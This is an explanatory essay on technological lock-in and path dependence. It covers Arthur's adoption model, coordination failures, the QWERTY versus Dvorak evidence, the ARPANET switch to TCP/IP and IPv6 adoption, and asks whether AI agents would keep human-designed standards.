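# Technological lock-in, legacy systems and whether AI agents would keep human-built standards

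## How standards become hard to leave

A technical standard is a shared convention that lets separately made things work together. One example is railway gauge, the distance between the two rails. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the economic historian Puffert traces back over two hundred years to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson knew the gauge from the mines there and used it for the first modern railways. Engineers since then have mostly favoured a broader gauge, but this made little difference because new lines had to connect with existing ones.

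Many software conventions have similar histories. Programmers designed languages, file formats and protocols (standards for how machines exchange messages) to suit the computers of the day and the people who would read and type the code. Some banks and governments still run programs written in COBOL, a business language from around 1960. An old system that stays in use because an organisation depends on it is called a legacy system.

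For most of the history of computing, the labour of writing a replacement was an obvious reason to keep legacy systems. AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. They weaken that reason because they reduce the labour of writing software. This raises the question of whether agents would still use languages, protocols and systems that people designed for people, or build something that suits machines better.

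Whether AI agents would keep a human-built system depends on which part of the system one means. A bank's payment system, for example, has an interface, an implementation and operators. The interface consists of the commands, file formats and observable behaviour that others rely on, including any quirks that other banks' programs have come to depend on. The implementation is the code and hardware behind the interface, which engineers can replace without users noticing if they do it correctly. The operators run the system, repair it and answer for its mistakes. An AI agent could rewrite all the code and leave the interface unchanged, so a prediction that AI will replace old software may be right about the code even if the file formats survive. An agent could also take over the operators' jobs without changing the code.

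### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Some products, such as the telephone, become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Economists call this a network effect. Increasing returns to adoption is a broader term for any situation in which each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter. The cause can be engineers' experience, as it was for supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once real ones were flying. Other technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive because builders use up the best dam sites first.

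Both examples come from the economist W. Brian Arthur's 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. His model reached a wide readership when he published it in a journal in 1989. Economists had known since Alfred Marshall in the nineteenth century that several firms with increasing returns cannot easily share a market, but they could not use theory to predict which firm would win. Arthur's idea was to follow the adoptions one at a time.

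The model has two new technologies, A and B, and a very large number of users who each own an obsolete machine. The machines fail at different times, and each owner must then immediately choose A or B and keep it for good. Half the users (Arthur's "R" type) naturally prefer A, and half (the "S" type) prefer B. Each user knows what both technologies offer at that moment and picks the better one, without looking ahead. Nobody owns or promotes either technology. An outside observer knows all of this except the order in which the machines will fail, which is what Arthur means by "small historical events."

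In Puffert's example of the model, a user's favourite technology is worth 10 at the start and the other is worth 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value.

| | Value of technology A | Value of technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type user | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |
| S-type user | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |

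At first everyone follows their own taste. Each R-type arrival raises A's lead by one and each S-type arrival lowers it by one, so the lead changes as if by coin toss. An S-type user will prefer A once 8 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) is greater than 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of B), which happens when A leads by more than 20. R-type users already prefer A, so from then on every arrival chooses A, its lead keeps growing, and B never recovers. Likewise, if B leads by more than 20, every later arrival chooses B.

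The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* points out that the time to lock-in is a gambler's ruin problem. A lead of exactly 20 leaves the S-type user indifferent. If she then sticks to her own taste, the process ends when the lead reaches 21 on either side. For a fair coin-toss walk that starts midway between two barriers, the average number of steps to reach one of them is the product of the two distances, here 21 × 21 = 441 arrivals. At the 441st arrival, a lead of 21 means 231 adopters against 210, or about 52% of the market, so lock-in can occur while market shares are still close. About half of all runs finish within some 335 arrivals, while roughly one in thirteen takes more than a thousand.

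Small early leads matter a good deal. If A gets seven ahead in the first few dozen arrivals, its chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds. Stronger network effects decide the winner sooner. If each earlier adopter added 0.5 instead of 0.1, a lead of five would be decisive, and reaching it would take 25 arrivals on average.

This is a simple case of path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of past events and not only on present costs and tastes. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) defines it more strictly for random processes, as the property that the long-run distribution of outcomes evolves as a consequence of the process's own history. With diminishing returns, the model has no path dependence, because both types of user switch to whichever technology is behind and the market settles near half and half whatever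 the order of arrival.

Arthur's process ends in lock-in, where no user gains by being the only one to leave a standard, even if all might gain by leaving together. Small inducements then have no effect. Once A leads by 100, A is worth 8 more than B to an S-type newcomer, so a subsidy of 1 or 2 for choosing B would not change anyone's choice.

In the example so far, neither technology is better overall, because whichever one wins, half the users are happy with it. Arthur also built a case in which users all have the same tastes and still settle on the technology that is worse in the long run. A is worth 10 plus 0.1 per earlier adopter, and B is worth only 4 but gains 0.3 per earlier adopter. B would be the better choice if both had more than 30 adopters each, and with 90 each it would be worth 31 against A's 19. But the first user compares 10 with 4 and takes A, the next user finds A slightly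 further ahead, and nobody ever adopts B.

These results depend on the assumptions. Arthur noted that if the benefits of adoption level off, both technologies can survive. In their review of the field, *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006), Farrell and Klemperer object that Arthur's users care only about past adopters, as if they were infinitely impatient. That assumption may suit a technology that improves with experience, but it suits a telephone network less well, because a telephone buyer also gains from everyone who joins later. Lock-in is not necessarily weaker when users look ahead, though. If they expect the leading technology to win, they may adopt it well before its lead is large enough to justify the choice on current value alone.

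### Why users fail to move together

Users in Arthur's model never change their minds. Whether the existing users of an established standard could agree to leave it is a harder question. In 1985 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner argued that the answer depends on what those users know about one another.

If two firms share an old standard, and both know that both would gain from moving together to a better one, the old standard does not survive. The firm that gets the first chance to move can switch safely because it knows the other will find it worthwhile to follow. In theory, the argument extends to any number of firms. Farrell and Klemperer find it fairly convincing for two firms but much less so for many, because the first mover has to trust a long chain of reasoning about what every later firm will do.

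Even two firms that would both gain by switching together can stay on the old standard if neither knows whether the other wants to switch. Suppose each firm earns 5 while both stay. A keen firm would earn 7 if both moved and 2 if it moved alone, while a reluctant firm would stay whatever the other did. Each firm knows its own preference and thinks there is a one-half chance that the other is keen. A keen firm that moved first would therefore expect to earn 4.5 on average, less than the 5 it earns by staying, so two keen firms would wait for each other indefinitely. With these numbers, a keen firm would move first only if it thought the other was more than 60% likely to follow.

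Farrell and Saloner use the term "excess inertia" for users' reluctance to switch to a better standard even when switching would benefit them overall. This can happen even when users are well informed. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) points out that when users can switch only gradually, the first to move bear a disproportionate share of the temporary burden of incompatibility. Farrell and Saloner compared such users to penguins at the edge of the ice, all wanting fish but none wanting to enter the water first. They also described the opposite problem, "excess momentum", in which new users rush to a new standard without considering the loss to those left on the old one. Still, inertia is often strong. Farrell and Klemperer repeat a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, then chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, that an incompatible improvement has to be "ten times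 better" to succeed.

Two firms that both want to switch can solve the problem by telling each other so, provided they believe each other. But talking works less well the more the parties' interests conflict, and Farrell and Klemperer note that it may not help even in the 1985 two-party model when preferences are private. A firm with a large investment in the old standard has a reason to exaggerate the difficulty of leaving it. The economist Timothy Simcoe found a similar problem in standards committees. In data from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's standards, delays were longer where participants had more patents or commercial interests at stake.

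AI agents may well communicate better than firms do. If they could exchange full estimates of their costs and benefits, in a form the other side could check, they would remove the doubt that keeps two firms on an old standard when both want to switch. They might also be more willing than people to rely on a long chain of reasoning about what later movers will do. Lock-in caused by not knowing what others want should therefore become rarer.

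Better communication between agents may not end lock-in that comes from conflicting interests. A company that profits from the old standard can tell its agent to refuse to switch or to give misleading answers. Better communication also doesn't change who bears the losses during months of incompatibility. A contract might, such as a promise to switch if nine other named users switch too. Farrell and Klemperer describe contingent contracts of this general kind as promising in theory but little used. If agents made them easy to negotiate and enforce, that would probably help users leave old standards more than faster communication would. Even agents that coordinate perfectly might agree to keep the old standard if it works well enough and switching takes money or effort.

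### Three degrees of path dependence

An old standard can persist without anyone having made a mistake. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) is the best-known attempt to separate such cases from mistakes. It is by Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists who doubt that markets often settle on the wrong technology. They divide path dependence into three degrees and illustrate them with VHS and Beta, the rival video cassette formats of the 1970s and 1980s.

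First-degree path dependence means that an early choice had lasting effects but did no harm. If VHS and Beta were equally good and VHS won by luck, the victory needs a historical explanation, but it left nobody worse off.

In second-degree path dependence, people regret a choice that was correct given what they knew at the time. Suppose Beta turned out years later to be the better format, and buyers could not have known this when they chose. They would now wish they had chosen Beta, but switching would cost more than it is worth.

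Third-degree path dependence requires that a better outcome was feasible, that someone knew or could have known this, and that people still failed to reach it. The dominance of VHS would meet these conditions if most early buyers preferred Beta but each chose VHS because they did not realise that others felt the same. It would also meet them if everyone today understood that a joint switch to Beta would more than repay its cost, but nobody switched.

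Only third-degree lock-in implies a remediable error, because it is the only kind in which people could actually take a better course. Liebowitz and Margolis do not think VHS's victory was such an error. They attribute it to the larger cassette, which held longer recordings. They add that a known error is an opportunity for profit. In Arthur's second example, an owner of technology B could sell it below cost to the first 30 users and earn the money back from later users. For third-degree lock-in to last, someone must know that B is better and fail to profit from it, while ordinary users know only their own immediate payoffs. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this combination unlikely.

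David, whose work on the typewriter keyboard started much of this argument, replied that path dependence is a property of certain random processes and that market failure is a separate question. Puffert adds that the cases economists usually cite involve imperfect foresight, so no remedy was available, but earlier events still determined the outcome. Both replies seem right, but neither shows that remediable errors are common. Liebowitz and Margolis's position has a difficulty too. They count the expense of getting everyone to agree as a cost like any other, so a standard that is merely too troublesome to replace is never an error, however bad it is.

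Their scheme is still useful here because it depends on costs, which change. People who kept an old system when replacing it would have taken 500 programmers five years may have been right to do so. If the cost of replacement falls far enough and they still keep the system, it may become a case of third-degree path dependence.

### The switching condition

A self-interested organisation should leave a standard when the present value of the benefits exceeds the total cost of switching. The essay *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) states roughly this condition. It counts as switching costs both the expense of obtaining, installing and learning the new technology and the value a user loses by leaving a large network.

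For judging what AI changes, a finer division helps:

present value of the gain > rewriting cost + verification cost + coordination cost + retraining cost

Rewriting cost is the cost of producing the replacement code or equipment. Verification cost is the cost of confirming that the replacement does what the old system did. Coordination cost is the cost of getting other users of the standard to change too, including the value lost until they do. Retraining cost is the cost of teaching users, human or AI, to work with the replacement. This report uses these four categories to compare cases. They are not an established theory, and real budgets will not always fit them.

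Suppose a new system would save a company $1 million a year for ten years. At an interest rate of 5%, those savings are worth about $7.7 million today. If rewriting the code costs $6 million and verification, coordination and retraining together cost $3 million, the company should keep its old system. If AI agents cut the rewriting cost by 90%, the total falls to $3.6 million and the company should switch. A second company with the same possible savings would pay $2 million for rewriting, $5 million for verification, $3 million for coordination and $1 million for retraining. Even if rewriting were free, its total would only fall from $11 million to $9 million, so it should keep its old system.

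Easier rewriting therefore frees some organisations but not others, depending on which obstacle was holding them back and whether AI also reduces it. AI can make switching less worthwhile too. Part of the gain from leaving an awkward old language is that people no longer have to struggle with it, and that part shrinks if an AI agent reads the old language without difficulty.

The condition can also hold for all the users of a standard taken together but fail for each of them separately. The two keen firms, for example, would have gained from moving together, but each had to allow for the chance that the other would stay.

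### Adapters

Users do not always have to choose between two standards, because an adapter can translate between them without either side having to change. Travel plugs are adapters, as are programs that open another program's files. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists adapters as one of four ways to make products work together, along with market contests, negotiation in committees and the decision of a dominant player. With an adapter, no single party bears the full burden of switching, and the two sides need not agree on a common standard first. Each publishes the details of its own interface and lets the other build the translation. Some quality is usually lost in the process. Users can also adopt both standards at once, as shops do when they accept several payment cards.

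With an adapter, an entrant with no users of its own can offer access to the old network from the first day. *Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters* (Sen, Jin and colleagues, 2010) describes this as a way for new network technologies to overcome an incumbent's installed base. In the switching condition, an adapter lowers the coordination cost, because a user who moves early can still reach everyone on the old network.

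An adapter also helps users who stay with the old standard. In Arthur's example, if every user has an adapter that delivers half the network value of the rival technology, an S-type user abandons B only when A leads by more than 40, and lock-in takes 1,681 arrivals on average instead of 441. If the adapter delivers nine tenths of the value, the necessary lead is more than 200 and the average passes 40,000 arrivals. Two standards that could not have coexisted for long can now do so almost indefinitely. With a good adapter, people on the old standard have less to gain from finishing the move, and many will not bother. AI agents that write replacements cheaply can write adapters cheaply too, so the fall in the price of code can also help old standards survive.

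Users of the old technology can also benefit by leaving newcomers to pay for the adapters. Choi (1995), in *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process*, analysed a new technology so good that every newcomer adopts it, with adapters that benefit both networks whichever side buys them. Each group would therefore like the other to pay. The old users will wait at least until the new network is so large that the benefit of reaching it covers the interest on an adapter's price. If the old network is big enough, newcomers would rather buy adapters on arrival than wait that long. The old users can then reach them and have no reason to buy adapters themselves. Newcomers go on paying even after they outnumber the old users. Choi assumes that old users never scrap what they have, so his model explains who pays for the adapters but not how long the old technology lasts.

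Adapters do not always benefit users as a whole. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that the availability of adapters can make market outcomes worse, partly because an imperfect adapter makes it tolerable to stay off the common standard, so fewer people enjoy full compatibility. They also found that a technology's only supplier may have an incentive to make conversion costly. In a video game example from Farrell and Simcoe, Atari developed a converter that would let owners of its machines play Nintendo games. Nintendo blocked it by asserting its intellectual property in an encryption chip inside each new game.

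## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over inefficient lock-in

The QWERTY keyboard is named after the first six letters of its top row. It dates from 1873 and is still the usual layout for English and, with small changes, for most languages in the Latin alphabet. Since 1985 economists have argued over whether it shows a market stuck with a poor standard. People often confuse the claim that QWERTY has outlived the machine it was designed for, which nobody disputes, with the claim that it is worse than a layout people could have had instead, for which the evidence is much weaker.

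### How the layout arose and spread

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a "Type Writer" in 1867. Each key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, out of the typist's sight. Typebars tended to clash when the typist struck keys in quick succession. If one stuck near the printing point, every later stroke hammered the same letter onto the page, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to make clashes rarer. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics made the final adjustments. One adjustment moved the R to where the full stop had been, which put all the letters of "type writer" in one row so that a salesman could impress customers by quickly typing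 the brand name.

No surviving document confirms that anyone meant to put all the letters of "typewriter" in the top row. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, calculated that if Sholes had arranged the letters at random, all seven would have landed there about once in 5,000 tries. Pure chance is therefore unlikely, though the calculation doesn't establish a motive.

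The machine cost $125 and sold badly at first. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, so another layout could still have replaced it. Some competing typewriters had no typebars to jam. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, offered an "Ideal" keyboard with DHIATENSOR in the home row, where the fingers rest. Those ten letters are enough to spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY, which the trade by then called "the Universal", as an option.

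### David's explanation

David traces the change to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the start. He argues that three features of the growing typing business then locked the layout in.

Paul David calls one cause of QWERTY's lock-in "technical interrelatedness." A typewriter and a typist's memory of the keys are useful only together, so firms choosing a machine had to consider which layout typists knew, and typists choosing a course had to consider which machines firms owned.

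Each firm that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more valuable, and each newly trained typist made the machines more valuable to employers. Typing schools had a similar incentive to choose QWERTY. These economies of scale lowered the cost per user of the whole system as it spread, much as in Arthur's model of competing technologies, on which David drew.

The last feature is the "quasi-irreversibility" of training. Manufacturers could change the layout of their machines cheaply, and more so as designs improved, but typists could not easily retrain. Manufacturers therefore profited by adapting their machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David points out that the organisation that did try retraining was the wartime US Navy, not an ordinary employer.

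This explains how a layout could persist whether or not it was any good. David went further and concluded that competition had driven the industry into "standardization on the wrong system". He based that conclusion on a comparison with a later rival layout.

### Tests of the Dvorak layout

August Dvorak, a professor of education at the University of Washington, patented his Simplified Keyboard with W. L. Dealey in the 1930s. He put the vowels under the left hand and the consonants that most often go with them under the right, so that the hands would alternate. Time magazine reported his finding that typists on the standard keyboard struck keys in the home row only 32% of the time. In *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard*, Parkinson (1972), an enthusiast who had converted his own typewriter, puts the figure for Dvorak's layout at 70%.

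The best-known evidence for the Dvorak keyboard comes from two Navy reports of 1944. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, produced the best-known evidence against it in a 1956 study for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article by Liebowitz and Margolis in the magazine *Reason*, describes the Navy reports, Strong's study and two smaller tests.

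| Study | Typists | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, 1944 | 14 retrained on Dvorak | 83 hours | From 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75% |
| Navy, 1944 | 18 given more training on QWERTY | About twice as long, according to Parkinson | A gain of 28% from 29 words a minute |
| Strong, 1956 | 10 retrained on Dvorak | Well over 100 hours | Back to their old QWERTY speed |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 retrained on Dvorak | 104 hours | 2.6% faster than before |
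| Oregon State University, 1978 | Typists retrained on Dvorak | 100 hours | Up to 97.6% of their old speed |

In the second phase of Strong's study, the ten typists who had regained their old speed on Dvorak continued training on it, while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill trained on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never repay its cost and advised the government to give its typists more practice on the keyboard they already used.

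The Navy concluded the opposite, reporting that the gain in speed would pay for the retraining within ten days of the typists' return to full-time work. Parkinson writes that the Navy then asked for bids on 2,000 Dvorak machines, but that the Treasury's procurement division refused. He repeats a rumour that officials feared spending $20 million to convert the government's 800,000 typewriters and as much again to convert them back if the experiment failed.

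The ten-day figure depends almost entirely on whether Dvorak really caused a speed gain of anything like 75%. If the only work lost is the 83 hours spent in training, a typist who comes back 75% faster makes it up in about 111 hours, or 14 working days, which is not far from the Navy's claim. With a 5% gain, it takes 1,660 hours, or more than 200 working days.

Liebowitz and Margolis give several reasons to doubt the Navy's comparison of Dvorak and QWERTY typists. The Navy report does not explain how the typists were chosen. The Dvorak group had normal intelligence scores and above-average dexterity but typed well below the Navy's own standard of competence, which suggests that they had plenty of room to improve on any keyboard. The Dvorak typists used newly overhauled machines, and the report does not state whether the QWERTY typists did. The Navy also calculated the two groups' gains differently.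 For the Dvorak group, it compared the first test with the last. Because three of the QWERTY typists scored zero at the start, it compared the average of that group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.

They also found that Dvorak, a lieutenant commander, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war. He owned the patent on his keyboard and had received at least $130,000 in research funding from the Carnegie Commission for Education. Strong reported that Dvorak had run the 1944 experiment himself. Lewin (2001) reviews their work mostly favourably in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, but treats Dvorak's part in the tests as a strong suspicion and notes that these facts don't prove bias.

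Strong was not neutral either. Parkinson quotes a letter from 1949, seven years before the government study, in which Strong opposed buying new keyboards and mentioned material he had developed to raise typing speeds on the standard one. Much of the test material from his study also seems to have been lost or destroyed, so nobody can recheck it. Lewin adds that Liebowitz and Margolis themselves admit the study has faults.

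Strong's figure for retraining time is still more believable than the Navy's, because typists in the two later tests also needed about 100 hours to get back to roughly their old speed. His claim that QWERTY is better in the long run has less support. Ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% ahead, and other reviewers have published much higher estimates. Dvorak probably has a small advantage, well below the Navy's figures.

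### A layout that suited its machine

In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), Kay later examined how well QWERTY had suited the typewriters of its time, using the Remington No. 7 of 1896. Its typebars hung in a circle, and jams occurred between neighbouring bars. Kay confirmed by repeated trials on a real machine that a single bar between two letters was enough to prevent them from jamming. Numbers and punctuation marks separated some of the letters in this way, but sixteen letters had to hang side by side, in the order QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK. Few of the adjacent pairs in that string appear together in English words.

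Kay counted how often letters that were neighbours in Remington's mechanism appear consecutively in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, which has about 135,000 words. He then worked out which letters would have been neighbours if Remington had connected other keyboards to the same mechanism.

| Layout | Neighbouring letters typed in succession | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 times | Once in 860 words |
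| Dvorak | 5,099 times | Once in 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 times | Once in 14 words |

A typist on this machine would have risked a jam every couple of lines with Dvorak and every few pages with QWERTY. Kay's counts suggest that Sholes arranged the keys so that people could type quickly without jamming the machine, although Parkinson and many others have written that he did it to slow typists down.

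The national variants fit the same pattern. In Italian, A and Z often occur together, as in "piazza" and "grazie". The Italian layout swaps Z with W, which Italian hardly uses. In Manzoni's novel *I promessi sposi*, the four letter pairs that the swap affects occur 3,375 times with the English layout and 3 times with the Italian one. The German layout swaps Y and Z, which cuts the equivalent count in a novel by Wilhelm Raabe from 146 to 14. Spanish typists, however, got QWERTY with no such swap, although the Italian layout would have reduced the count in one Spanish novel from 1,330 to 1. Kay suggests that manufacturers may not have thought the Spanish-speaking market worth the effort.

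These advantages did not last. In 1897 Underwood introduced a typewriter whose bars struck the front of the paper, so that typists could see their work. Its typebars were arranged differently, so the QWERTY layout no longer fit the mechanism. Underwood kept QWERTY anyway because typists already knew it, and jams remained a problem for decades. Dvorak would have jammed less than QWERTY on these machines. IBM's Selectric, which had no typebars, finally made jamming irrelevant in the early 1960s.

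Kay accepts David's account of lock-in but rejects the idea that QWERTY was inferior and arose by accident. He makes a good case for his explanation of the layout's origin, although he infers Sholes's method from the results because no record of it survives. He has less evidence about what happened afterwards. His counts are irrelevant to QWERTY's contest with the Ideal keyboard, which ran on machines without typebars, and by his own account the layout's main technical merit disappeared soon after 1900.

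### Was the standard inferior?

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they point out that by repeating the ten-day figure, David was alleging a remediable error and not merely a lasting effect of an early choice.

That figure is hard to reconcile with David's own theory. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, a single employer could profit from it without waiting for others to change, and would lose little if the typists left a year later. Liebowitz and Margolis put the implied return at 2,200% a year and ask why no firm with a large typing pool took it. An advantage of 5% is much easier to reconcile with lock-in, because many employers would reasonably decline to spend 100 hours retraining each typist for it. But the loss from keeping QWERTY would then also be small.

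Kay's 2011 paper draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. It argues that a product that is 2% to 6% better should normally win in a competitive market, so Dvorak's failure suggests that something stood in its way. This is compatible with the critics' view of the evidence, since the barriers to adopting Dvorak could be real even if the gain was modest.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that QWERTY earned its position against serious competition. Writing in Reason, they use newspaper reports to show that typing contests were common and that Frank McGurrin, who won a famous one in Cincinnati in July 1888, had close rivals. In the usual story, he was the only touch typist alive and happened to use a Remington. About a week after Cincinnati, he won in New York with 95.8 words a minute, against 95.2 for May Orr. In early 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes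 on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Buyers could evidently see the alternatives perform. But contest speeds depend heavily on the typist, and if someone could type that fast on a Caligraph, speed probably wasn't why QWERTY won.

Their best-known counterexample is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax was on the market before VHS, but VHS overtook it, helped by its longer recording time. This disproves the popular version of lock-in, in which whatever comes first must win, but not Arthur's model, in which a small lead can still be reversed. Video recorders also differ from keyboards in that a Betamax owner who bought a VHS machine might have had to give up some tapes, but did not need weeks of retraining, as a typist changing keyboard layouts would.

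Critics can also cite laboratory evidence. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites an experiment published in 2009 by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of participants staying with an inferior product. The experiment is useful evidence on whether people can coordinate, but a laboratory market cannot easily reproduce years of practice on one keyboard.

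David (1999) answered the sceptics in a combative paper, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, but did not defend the Navy tests. He treated path dependence and market failure as separate questions, so he thought the concept of path dependence would survive even if QWERTY turned out to be the best keyboard available. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet found it profitable to switch. David thought this challenge was circular, because it assumes that private firms would correct any market failure. He also argued that once a market is shown to have strong network effects, economists have no reason to presume that it produced a good outcome, so those who believe it did should have to prove it.

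David's point about the burden of proof is not very convincing here, because he was the one who had called QWERTY the wrong system. Network effects remove the presumption that a market chose well without creating a presumption that it chose badly. McCloskey's question is also a fair test of the ten-day claim, because a firm with its own typing pool could have kept most of the gain.

David also made the underappreciated point that comparing keyboards today leaves out any harm the standard did in the past, on manual typewriters of various designs. Kay's finding about front-strike machines is evidence about how the layout performed on one of those designs. QWERTY may have been the right choice in 1873, somewhat harmful for much of the twentieth century, and nearly harmless now that few people type all day for a living.

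### The cost that remains

In the 1980s, Apple's IIc computer had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. David doubted that many people would use it. Liebowitz and Margolis note that the cost of converting a computer keyboard, apart from retraining, has fallen to essentially zero, and that few people have converted.

Software has thus removed one of the four kinds of switching cost, the cost of producing the replacement. Verification takes a minute, because the user can press each key and look at the screen. Coordination costs are small too, because an email contains the same characters whether it is typed on a Dvorak or a QWERTY keyboard. Shared computers, printed keys and typing lessons still impose some coordination costs, which may be why even beginners, who have nothing to unlearn, generally start with QWERTY. For people who already use QWERTY, the main obstacle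 is about 100 hours of practice for an uncertain gain of a few per cent.

A software agent needs almost no retraining to change layouts. It usually passes characters straight to a program and uses no keyboard layout. If it operates a computer through simulated key presses, it needs a table that matches keys to characters, and it can load a different table immediately. People each have to retrain separately, so at 100 hours each, 1,000 typists need 100,000 hours, whereas 1,000 agents can use copies of the same table. AI models do pick up habits from their training data, but these matter more when they choose programming languages and tools, because a keyboard layout is simple enough to state in full.

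An AI agent would have no reason to switch from QWERTY to Dvorak, even though switching would be easy for it. Dvorak's claimed benefit is less finger movement, which doesn't matter to an agent that doesn't type by hand. If the agent shares a computer with people who type, changing the layout would force them to relearn how to type without benefiting the agent.

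## Replacing internet protocols and encryption standards

A computer that changes its network protocol can lose contact with every machine that keeps the old one, so replacing a protocol takes much more coordination than changing a keyboard layout, which a typist can do without affecting anyone else. Engineers replaced the basic protocol of the early internet in 1983, and since 1998 they have been trying to replace its successor. Governments and companies are also replacing much of the world's encryption because the older methods are becoming unsafe, and as with the two protocols, having the new software has not been enough.

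### The ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP

ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began installing a research network called the ARPANET in 1969. The network's computers exchanged data with a protocol called NCP. ARPA later funded networks that ran over radio and satellite links, and NCP was not good enough for them. In 1973 researchers began work on a replacement that would let computers on all these networks communicate. The result was TCP/IP, which the Defense Department made its official standard in March 1982, according to the Internet Society (2016).

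In *NCP/TCP transition plan*, Postel (1981) told every organisation with a host to start work on TCP/IP by 1 January 1982 and to be ready by 1 January 1983, when NCP would go out of service. Each organisation was responsible for the software on its own machines.

The hosts could not all change at once, so a few that ran both protocols served as relays. A user on a TCP-only host who wanted to use an NCP-only host logged in to a relay and opened a second connection from there. Postel worried about overloading the relays, and estimated the load by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts. On his figures, which he called speculative, it would peak in September 1982 at 85 × 45 = 3,825. If the first 200 hosts had split evenly between the two protocols, it would have been 10,000. His estimate was lower because hosts that ran both protocols needed no relay.

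Estimates of the number of machines vary with what people counted. Postel expected the total to grow from 200 to 250 during 1982. *Summary of Smallberg Surveys* (Westine, Smallberg and Postel, 1983) gives 37 hosts as 11% of the total, which implies about 340, but that count covered the whole early internet. btw.media's *The flag day that changed authority* gives 128 as the number of host-table entries for machines outside the ARPANET. If both counts used the same table, a little over 200 machines were on the ARPANET, close to Postel's projection. InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* gives about 400, which is probably too high.

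The Defense Communications Agency, which operated the ARPANET, could make these hosts change because it controlled the IMPs, the small computers that carried data between them. In *Memories of Flag Day?*, Malis (2023) recalls adding a setting to the IMPs that allowed or blocked NCP for each host. On 1 January 1983, Malis turned NCP off for every host without an approved exception, and the IMPs began to discard those hosts' NCP messages.

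Operators whose hosts were not ready telephoned to ask for more time, and the list of exceptions grew for several days before it shrank. By the end of the year very few NCP-only hosts remained. Braden (2013), in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, remembers the day as almost a non-event for UCLA's central computer, which had run TCP/IP for years, while people with TOPS-20 machines spent days debugging around the clock.

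The new software also had bugs. *ARPAnet converted to TCP/IP* (Natalie, 2018) describes a system that crashed repeatedly in the weeks before the deadline because a colleague at the University of Maryland had tried to "ping" it, or send it a routine message to check that it responded. *Who Talks TCP?* (Smallberg, 1983) reports that 181 of the 234 hosts whose owners listed them as offering remote login over TCP accepted a connection when tested on 22 February 1983. Some of the others may just have been switched off.

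The switch needed a deadline because a host with both protocols could easily keep NCP, and as long as enough hosts did so, the rest could put off converting. Malis thinks NCP would have lasted much longer without enforcement. Writing the software took effort, but that does not explain the deadline, because many sites had run the new protocol on the ARPANET for years, as Natalie notes.

### IPv4 and IPv6

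IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that the ARPANET adopted, is still in use. Its addresses are 32 bits long, so there are only 2³², or about 4.3 billion. That was plenty for a few hundred hosts but is too few for today's phones and computers, and the central pool of unallocated addresses ran out in 2011. IPv6, which dates from 1998, uses 128-bit addresses and allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them.

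IPv4 and IPv6 machines cannot communicate directly. Every packet of data carries the addresses of its sender and recipient, and an IPv4 packet has only 32 binary digits for each, too few for an IPv6 address. An IPv4-only machine therefore cannot send anything to an IPv6 address. Engineers looked early on for a protocol that would incorporate IPv4 unchanged and connect the two, but none proved workable, according to *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.

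The usual solution is to run both protocols, which engineers call dual stack. A dual-stack phone has both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address. When its user opens a website, the phone looks up the site's name and receives the site's IPv4 address, its IPv6 address or both. APNIC's *How we measure* (2025) explains that a modern browser should prefer IPv6 if the two routes are about equally fast. But the phone still needs an IPv4 address to reach sites that have not adopted IPv6, so running both protocols does little to ease the shortage until most other people do the same.

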